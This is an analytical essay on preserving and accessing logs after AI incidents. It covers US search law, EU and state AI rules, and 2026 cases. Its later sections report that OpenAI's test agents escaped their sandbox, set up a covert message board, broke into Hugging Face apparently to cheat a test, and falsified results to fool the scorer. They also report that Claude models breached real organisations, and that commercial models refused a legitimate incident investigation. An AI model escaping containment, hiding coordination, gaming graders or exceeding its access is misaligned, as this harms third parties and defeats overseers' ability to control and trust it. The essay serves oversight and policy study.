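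No judge has to approve these requests. Instead, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and the Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026.

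Neither article provides a faster procedure for records that will soon disappear. Suppose the Office learns of an incident after three weeks and gives the developer two weeks to answer. The deadline would fall on day 35, but a developer that deletes logs after 30 days would no longer have the relevant ones. The Office could avoid this by asking the developer to preserve them on the day it learns of the incident, though neither article expressly gives it the power to order this.

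### When a company searches for the government

Officials can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by having the developer do the searching. Gorsuch noted in *Chatrie* that the amendment covers a private party acting as an "instrument or agent" of the government. He thought Google had acted as one when the warrant compelled it to search users' records. In less obvious cases, some federal appeals courts ask whether officials knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help them or had its own reasons.

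If an engineer has opened the log for her employer and a detective then asks her to look for a former employee's name, she would be searching on the detective's behalf if she did so. When he asks, she should note the time and what she has already read, and from then on read only what the company's own inquiry requires.

Gorsuch took the phrase from *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which also contains some of the best support for immediate access under a general rule. Federal regulations required railways to test crews' blood and urine after serious accidents. The Court treated the tests as government searches but upheld them without warrants, partly because alcohol and drugs would leave the workers' bodies during any delay. A US law that required developers to examine their logs after every serious AI incident might be upheld for similar reasons.

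But the railway regulations specified in advance which accidents led to testing, so supervisors had little discretion. An engineer who decides alone to open a customer's log has no such rule to limit her. The railway tests were also meant to prevent accidents, not to convict anyone, and the workers had chosen a heavily regulated job. Finally, the railways could not preserve the evidence without taking a sample from the worker, whereas a developer can usually preserve a log without reading it.

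## When the developer sets the deletion schedule and investigates itself

Neither Tyler McNeely nor the officer who arrested him could have slowed the breakdown of alcohol in McNeely's blood. In the database case, somebody at the developer chose the midnight deadline, and somebody there can usually change it. If the company had picked a longer period or let its on-call staff pause the deletion, the engineer would have had no emergency. But two years before *McNeely*, the Supreme Court had largely rejected the argument that people can't rely on an emergency they could have prevented.

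### Police who cause their own emergency

The Supreme Court case *Kentucky v. King* (2011) began with an undercover purchase of crack cocaine outside a Lexington apartment complex. Uniformed officers chased the dealer into a breezeway, heard a door shut and smelled burnt marijuana. There were two apartments at the end. A colleague had radioed that the dealer was running to the one on the right, but the officers had already left their cars and didn't hear him. The smell was coming from the apartment on the left, so they banged on that door as loudly as they could and shouted that they were police.

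They then heard things moving inside, concluded that somebody was about to destroy drugs, and kicked in the door. They found Hollis King, who was not the man they were chasing, with his girlfriend and a guest. They also found marijuana and powder cocaine. A court sentenced King to 11 years in prison.

The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful. It assumed there had been an emergency, but held that police couldn't rely on it because they should have foreseen that knocking would make the occupants destroy evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. Justice Alito wrote that police lose the emergency exception if they create the emergency by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to violate it. Anyone may knock on a door, so these officers could still rely on the exception.

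Alito rejected every stricter test that lower courts had tried. Under his rule, it doesn't matter whether officers could foresee the emergency, had enough evidence for a warrant but didn't apply for one, departed from good police practice, or deliberately planned to avoid the warrant requirement. He reasoned that people rarely destroy valuable drugs unless they fear the police, so in a sense police nearly always cause these emergencies. A foreseeability test would also require judges to decide how predictable the destruction of evidence must be to rule out a warrantless search. Alito gave the example of a suspect who might have entered any of 20 apartments, and asked whether officers who knocked on one at random should have expected the people inside to start flushing drugs.

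The Court left the Kentucky courts to decide whether the noises in King's apartment amounted to a real emergency. In a footnote, Alito saw a strong argument against allowing the exception when police without a warrant threaten to come in unless somebody opens the door.

Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, would have required the urgency to exist when police arrive. Nothing suggested that King and his friends were worried about the police before the knock, so in her view the officers could have sought a warrant with little risk of losing evidence. She feared that police would now routinely "knock, listen, then break the door down".

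### Why *King* is a poor guide for a developer

A private company acting on its own can't violate the Fourth Amendment, so a developer doesn't violate it by deleting its logs after 30 days. Read literally, *King* would therefore excuse the engineer, however careless her employer had been. The detective who wants the log had no part in setting the deletion schedule, so he hasn't created the emergency either. The argument that a foreseeable, preventable deadline can't justify emergency access therefore needs support from somewhere other than *King*.

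But Alito's reasons apply much better to a knock on a door than to a deletion schedule. He wrote that occupants who try to destroy evidence "have only themselves to blame" for the search that follows. The customers whose messages are in the log did not choose to destroy anything. Officers can only guess how occupants will react to a knock, whereas the developer knows when its schedule will delete the log. Alito also wanted to protect officers who have to decide in seconds, but a company can take weeks to choose a retention period.

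Ginsburg's test wouldn't settle the matter, because the deletion timer was already running when the engineer first heard about the incident. Her objection to police who skip a warrant they had time to get would still apply to a company that had months to set up a way to pause deletion.

*King* is about whether police lose the right to rely on a real emergency if they caused it, while *McNeely* is about whether there was a real emergency, which depends on whether they had time to get approval. If the engineer can still pause the deletion, she has no emergency, so *King* is relevant only when the deletion is two minutes away and nobody can pause it. It seems fair to excuse her then, since she didn't write the schedule. It would be much less fair to let the company rely on the same deadline after its next incident. Justice Crothers gave a similar warning in *Sauter* about police who neglect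 faster warrant procedures.

### The duty to preserve evidence

Civil courts hold companies responsible for their own deletion schedules. Anyone who can reasonably foresee a lawsuit has a common-law duty to preserve relevant information. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) limits what a federal judge may do when someone breaches that duty by losing electronic records, but the rule does not itself create a duty, as Grimm (2015) explains on the Federal Judicial Center's website.

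Before imposing any measure, the judge must find that the party should have preserved the records, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the lost records can't be restored or replaced. If the loss hurts the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge may impose the harshest sanctions only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. In that case, the judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case in the opponent's favour.

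A customer that has just lost its live order database may well sue, and the developer would probably realise this within the hour. Suppose the developer still lets the log expire at midnight. If the cloud host's records contain the same information as the log, the judge should do nothing. If no substitute exists and the developer forgot, the judge might let the customer tell the jury about the missing log, or stop the developer from using evidence that the log might have contradicted. If the developer let the log expire to keep it out of court, the customer could win the case on that basis.

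Even gross carelessness is not enough for the harshest sanctions because a party that loses records by accident may have lost something that would have helped it, according to the drafting committee's notes reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*. The committee also treats routine, good-faith deletion as relevant to whether a party acted reasonably, but adds that a party may have to interrupt the routine when it expects a lawsuit. According to notes on an earlier version of the rule, a party can't exploit routine deletion by letting it destroy records the party has to keep.

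This is a better model for a developer than *King*. The duty falls on whoever controls the records, and they can meet it by stopping the deletion. The duty doesn't permit anyone to read private messages early.

The rule also has a large gap, because it does not apply to anything a company deletes before it has a duty to preserve evidence. The gap includes logs that expire before anyone notices an incident and prompts that a provider discards under zero data retention. A developer worried only about lawsuits therefore has some reason to delete data sooner. If an agent nearly causes a disaster but hurts nobody, the developer may never have a lawsuit to foresee, and so may never have a duty to preserve the evidence.

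### What prosecutors will ask

Federal prosecutors now have instructions to examine a developer's choice of deletion schedule. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for assessing compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is the internal system a company uses to prevent and detect breaches of the law, and prosecutors consider its quality when they decide whether to bring charges.

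In a nine-page guidance memo, Attorney General Todd Blanche says prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned about and did, and of what the AI system did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). His sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

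Blanche gave zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should test, by asking whether it was reasonable given the risks of the company's AI use and whether the company kept other evidence. Robinson imagines an agent that reprices a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books an order overnight with no employee involved. A company that kept none of that agent's prompts, outputs or tool calls would have trouble explaining the deal to an investigator. Zero retention would be easier to justify for an assistant that drafts birthday messages.

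The memo does not oblige anyone to keep logs. Its text, quoted in Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026), "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular recordkeeping procedure. It may still influence companies, because prosecutors can give credit to a programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Blanche wrote that detecting a problem in time to fix and report it can strongly support a finding that the programme worked. A company with no records will find it harder to detect problems in time.

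The incentive applies only to conduct that might be criminal. Under the guidance, unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, so a developer whose agent deletes a database by mistake has little reason to fear prosecution. The memo is also too new for anyone to know how strictly prosecutors will apply it, and the department's AI task force may revise it. But Blanche wants prosecutors to ask whether a company made reasonable choices before an investigation, unlike Alito, who refused to ask whether police had followed good practice before an emergency.

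### Privacy reasons for deleting quickly

Developers can reply that they delete logs quickly because of customer expectations and privacy laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Hospitals and law firms may insist on zero retention, and deleted logs can't be stolen. Robinson lists the treatment of retention choices made to comply with privacy laws as an issue to watch, so a company can't yet be sure that prosecutors will accept this explanation.

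Privacy is a good reason for developers not to store every conversation for years, but a much weaker reason for refusing to save one session after an incident. Even the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for a legal claim. A hospital that uses zero retention can also keep its own record of everything except, perhaps, the model's reasoning trace.

The privacy argument also weakens the case for emergency access. If a company deletes logs to protect its customers' privacy, the coming deletion is a poor reason to read their messages without approval, because doing so would take away the privacy the schedule was supposed to give them. To be consistent, the company should either seal the log and ask for approval to read it, or let it expire.

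### An investigator with a stake

In her *King* dissent, Ginsburg relied on the principle from *Johnson* that police should present their evidence to a neutral magistrate. A magistrate has no stake in what the police find, whereas a developer investigating its own agent may face a lawsuit, a delayed product or a lost contract, depending on the result.

This conflict of interest may tempt a developer to search too little. In *Johnson*, Justice Jackson was worried about the opposite problem. Police want to find evidence, so they may search too much, and a magistrate can stop them. In the database case, the developer's staff might discover that the customer's instruction was ambiguous and close the inquiry without testing whether the model makes the same mistake when the instruction is clear. An approver can refuse an excessive request but normally has no power to order a more thorough investigation.

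Prior approval therefore protects customers' privacy but doesn't make the investigation impartial. An impartial investigation needs someone without a stake in the outcome to help decide which questions to ask, or at least to be able to repeat the work, which requires the original records. If the engineer reads the log at 11:50 and it is deleted at midnight, her notes are the only account of what it contained, and she works for the company that might be at fault. She may be honest, but the customer can't check. With a sealed copy, an outsider could check her conclusions months later.

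### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that all three laws share the same four-category definition of these incidents.

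Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer has to report this deception only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

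The deleted database would not qualify. Arnold and Llerena thought that even the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models arguably fell outside the definition, and California officials later said the breach did not meet the state's threshold. Arnold and Llerena also point out that, under the fourth category, a developer needs to know whether a model was being deceptive to know whether it must report, but often can't tell until somebody has investigated.

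According to Arnold and Llerena, the laws require the reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. A regulator reading one might not learn what instructions the model had, how hard it was to escape the test environment, or how long the developer took to notice. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the laws also don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. It seems that a developer could file its report on time, let the logs expire on schedule and still comply with all three laws, although it might breach its common-law duty if it expected a lawsuit.

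A short reporting deadline helps a little. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). If the developer deletes logs after 30 days, an official who hears about an incident on day three has nearly four weeks to ask the developer to preserve them. But the official has to think to ask, and the developer may be free to refuse.

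Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to do so. An auditor could notice that a company never records its agents' tool calls, which would help with future incidents. But if an incident happens a month after an audit, a log kept for 30 days will be deleted about ten months before the next audit.

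### Proposals for independent investigation

To fill these gaps, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules specifying what data developers must preserve. The two proposals depend on each other, since without preservation rules an outside investigator who arrives after two months can examine only what the developer decided to keep. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, which would help responders choose the right records to preserve.

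GovAI proposes extending reporting to incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use of its models. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures that investigators find, and someone would confirm the fixes and share the lessons with other companies. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent external investigation.

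Others want governments to take a larger role in investigations. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, calls for a government evaluation of systemic failures, which could lead to regulation. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers because officials often don't know which details they need until after a serious event. They also think outside auditors would be well placed to gather the facts. Developers have accepted part of this programme. Their industry body's May paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), supports prompt notice to "the right sets of actors", but a company can support that and still object to outsiders examining its logs.

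The developer's strongest objection to an outside investigation is that its own engineers know the system better. They know what each record means, which tests are possible and how the model behaved last month. An official from a state agency might need weeks to learn what the engineers can explain in an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board has a workable compromise for aviation. It lets an aircraft manufacturer's engineers take part in a crash investigation but decides the probable cause itself. Someone investigating an AI system could likewise have the developer's staff run the queries while she chooses the questions and sees the unedited results.

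Speed matters most in the first hours, when the developer has to stop the agent and repair the damage, and it shouldn't wait for an outsider before doing so. If the developer makes a sealed copy of the evidence during those hours, an outside investigator can begin a week later without losing anything in it. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for reports, with a simple notice at first if more would interfere with the response, and a fuller account once the incident is over.

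The security objection is more serious for weights than for logs, but an incident log may still describe an unpatched flaw or a working attack. Clear confidentiality rules, which Arnold and Llerena consider essential, would reduce the danger. So would having investigators work on the developer's premises, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, but an investigator who can use only the developer's tools depends partly on the developer to show her everything.

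Outside investigators can have conflicts of interest too. An auditing firm that the developer chooses and pays may want its contract renewed, so someone else should appoint the investigator after a serious incident. Good investigators will also be scarce, which is a reason to reserve them for cases such as an agent that changes hospital patients' doses. For the deleted order database, giving the customer a copy of the relevant log and letting it hire its own expert would probably be enough.

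Employees may say less if they expect an investigator to share what they say with a prosecutor or the customer's lawyers. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. This could lead companies to report more incidents, but it could also let a negligent developer escape responsibility by confessing first. A sensible pilot would protect the report but still allow claims for the underlying harm, and it would exclude any developer that let its logs expire after it knew about the incident.

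## What the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own past tests and found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems too. All three companies published accounts, but none describes an investigator who had to open protected records without approval because they were about to disappear. The closest case involves logs that Hugging Face took from someone else's machine while fighting off the attack.

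### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet. An internal server supplied them with software packages. On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent used that server to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents then began using the server to leave each other messages.

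According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May. A security alert led responders to the board again on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

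OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, apparently looking for ways to cheat on the test. Losey reports in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that Hugging Face saw strong signs of an intrusion on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the breach. It disclosed its part publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

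Some of OpenAI's staff had therefore seen warning signs for almost two months. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. It doesn't mention anyone waiting for permission to look at the records. Faster access to more logs would have helped the leaders only if somebody had known what to look for.

### What OpenAI's repairs removed

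OpenAI wrote that rebuilding the server "had the side effect of clearing the message board", but at least some record of the earlier messages must have survived. OpenAI's longer technical report dates messages from before the rebuild to the minute, including the one on 12 May. It also says that staff took the damaged server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. The messages could have survived in that storage or in the agents' own transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions.

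The rebuild threatened the records, and staff protected them by keeping the old storage. This does not seem to have delayed the repair much. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a replacement server online by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. The incident is a good counterexample to the claim that a risk of losing evidence always justifies access without approval.

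Preserved files also helped OpenAI connect the two investigations. The agents had been storing material in an outside account, and on 20 July responders arranged to preserve those files and then take them off public view. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the account and the name of OpenAI's server, so the two companies would probably have made the connection eventually, but deleting the files immediately might have delayed it.

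The effect of other repairs that day on the evidence is less clear. OpenAI's staff disabled 311 areas of the package server that the agents had used for messages, which would not necessarily have destroyed the contents. But they also wiped and reinstalled machines that the agents had compromised, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone copied the memory or disks first. If nobody did, some evidence may be gone. Emergency access would have been an odd remedy because these were OpenAI's own machines, and staff who could wipe them could presumably have copied them.

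### Missing and altered records

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view of the records that survived. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, partly because the agents' machines had sometimes reset and erased recent activity. METR estimated that it had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

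Those resets happened while the agents were working, so an engineer who skipped approval on 20 July could not have recovered what the resets erased. To save it, OpenAI would have needed a system that copied each action somewhere else as it happened.

The agents also falsified some of the results recorded in their own transcripts to try to fool the test's automated scorer. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All of these examples were small and obvious, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or different runs.

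METR also could not rule out changes to the message board. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator access that could have let them edit or delete messages, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought this access was unlikely to have changed much, because it had seen agents try to delete messages and fail. The risk of tampering is still the incident's best argument for acting fast, since each extra hour gave the agents another chance. OpenAI needed to lock them out and copy the board quickly, but the copy would not have changed while people waited for permission to read it.

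### Logs on somebody else's machine

Hugging Face had a harder problem, because some of the best evidence was outside its own systems. Its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face had retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base. It used those logs to reconstruct the actions, which it then checked against its own records.

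According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the machine provided computing power that Modal, a cloud company, had rented to a customer. The customer's application let anyone on the internet submit and run code, and the agents had taken it over. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline doesn't mention whether Modal or its customer agreed to let the logs be retrieved.

If neither did, this was access without approval to records that could have disappeared at any moment. Hugging Face described the attackers as using a swarm of short-lived machines, and the attack took place over a weekend, when it may be hard to reach the right person at another company. The logs also proved extremely useful. Someone arguing for emergency access could reasonably start with this case.

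The example supports only the weaker claim that losing evidence is sometimes a good enough reason. Hugging Face was also stopping a live attack, so it could have justified its actions by the danger alone, as the police did when they entered the kitchen in *Brigham City*. It also isn't clear that the evidence would have failed the three-times test. Modal might have been able to suspend the machine and keep a copy if someone had phoned, but no public information shows how long that would have taken.

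Some of the agents' files were in public repositories, where anyone could read them without permission. The security company HiddenLayer listed 544 files in two such repositories and retrieved 510. Outsiders can use its copies to check part of what OpenAI and Hugging Face have said. The copies may also contain other people's stolen passwords, so even public files need careful handling.

### The model that refused to help

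Hugging Face had plenty of attack logs, covering roughly 15,000 to 17,000 events according to Losey, but needed AI to make sense of them quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from the attacker.

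Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, described one of these refusals in an interview that Losey quotes. During the attack, Hugging Face received the reply "I'm not allowed to touch cybersecurity" from a closed model, which customers can use only through its developer's service. The reply included a referral to an application process for an approved corporate programme. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The company says this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

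This is evidence that needing approval can slow the response to an attack. Applying to a corporate programme is a poor option when an intruder is moving through your systems. But Hugging Face already had the right to read its own logs, and needed approval only to use a particular tool on them. It doesn't report losing any records because of the refusals, or say how long they delayed its work.

Letting anyone who claims an emergency past the filters would also help attackers, who could make the same claim. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack. METR's researchers ran into similar filters when they used an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts, and OpenAI gave them a version without the cybersecurity filters. OpenAI could easily verify who they were because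 they were already working there with its permission.

### Who examined OpenAI's records

OpenAI decided which outsiders could examine its records. It brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its main findings and assist its lawyers. Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

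The researchers could ask for data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the later attack on its own systems. The company's handling of the investigation was also out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

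The researchers arrived 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The delay seems to have done little harm, because OpenAI had kept the main records and could supply more of them when asked. The researchers had about 285 transcripts on their first two visits. OpenAI provided a set of 1,196 for the third visit, and METR expanded and revised its report. The researchers learned only then that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

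The researchers relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and it sometimes made serious errors. For example, an AI agent preparing a draft chart overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. A single hurried look would have left mistakes like that uncorrected. OpenAI's own investigation involved more than seven billion logs, according to Losey. A person reading one log a second nonstop would need about 220 years to read them all.

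OpenAI treated the weights more strictly than the logs. By 23 July, it had shut down the workloads using the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked down the weights. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It later moved the models into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. METR could not run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

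The weights were therefore preserved without anyone needing emergency access. But because they stayed sealed, METR could not test how the model would behave in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Developers may have security reasons to refuse, but they and METR can settle that without a deadline.

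### Anthropic's old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. In each one, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems after a mistake in the test's setup left an internet connection open, though Claude had been told it had no internet access.

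The earliest incidents dated from April, so the transcripts had lasted about three months. A wider search then found a fourth case, from January. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the first review had missed a separate batch of transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic discovered the January case in August, about seven months after it happened.

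Anthropic had no reason to open these records urgently without approval, since it owned them and they had already lasted for months. Keeping them also let it correct its first search. In one incident, Claude published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An investigator would have had only that hour to find the public copy, but Anthropic could still read Claude's reasoning in the transcript during its July review.

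The organisations that Claude broke into may have lost their own evidence. Anthropic notified its testing partner and tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. If an organisation affected in April kept its logs for only 60 days, they would have expired by the end of June. It would then have to rely largely on the transcript held by Anthropic, whose model had attacked it.

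That makes outside review more important. Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts and to the relevant models. METR could then run the models to test how they behave, which it was unable to do with OpenAI's main model.

### Why tests are an easier case

All these incidents began in tests, so the developers' logs did not contain customers' chatbot conversations. The developers or their partners had written the tasks, and the developers controlled the transcripts. In the deleted-database case, the engineer needs approval mainly because the log contains a customer's messages. That reason is much weaker for a log of a model attempting an invented hacking exercise.

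Test transcripts can still raise privacy concerns. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. OpenAI's agents took private files and credentials from Hugging Face. The transcript of a test that goes wrong in this way may contain other people's private data or credentials, so the developer should restrict access to it as carefully as it would to a customer's log.

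The developers had also kept these test records longer than many customer logs last. The table compares the records' age with 30 days, the maximum that several services set for keeping ordinary business logs.

| Event | When the developer found it or linked it to the breach | Approximate age of the records | Would they survive 30-day deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent note at OpenAI, 12 May | 20 July | 69 days | No |
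| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days | Yes |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, April | 24 July | 3 months | No |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | August | 7 months | No |

An internal team at OpenAI had noticed some of the message-board activity in late May and could have saved the first note if it had understood the note's importance. If Anthropic's logs had expired on that schedule, emergency permission to open them would have been useless, because nobody knew there was an emergency until long after the logs would have been gone.

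### The states' letter

Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had also sent OpenAI a formal legal notice. They told the company to preserve every record of the incident, including any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself".

By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about three weeks. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have deleted those from the 4 July outage the day before Stan's report. The letter could protect only what OpenAI still had, and the company had already been preserving evidence for weeks. But the letter made any later deletion much harder to excuse as an accident.

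If OpenAI complied, officials could subpoena the records without fear of losing them in the meantime, so they had no need to claim immediate access on the grounds that evidence might disappear.

### Losses that nobody noticed

These cases are a poor guide to how often evidence disappears, because people could study them only if enough evidence had survived. Suppose another developer's model broke into a company in April, and the developer deleted the transcript in May. A review in July would find nothing, and the developer could honestly report no incidents. The victim might never learn what had happened.

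KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and others had not disclosed any escapes, but that did not prove their models had behaved better, especially since California law did not require them to report this kind of test failure.

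The published accounts also depend heavily on information from the companies themselves. METR did not examine how OpenAI ran its investigation, so it could not establish whether staff had bypassed an approval rule or wiped a machine too early. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to store and search very large numbers of transcripts. A small company with one engineer on call might have lost the same evidence overnight, and might not have known enough about the incident to notice that it was missing.
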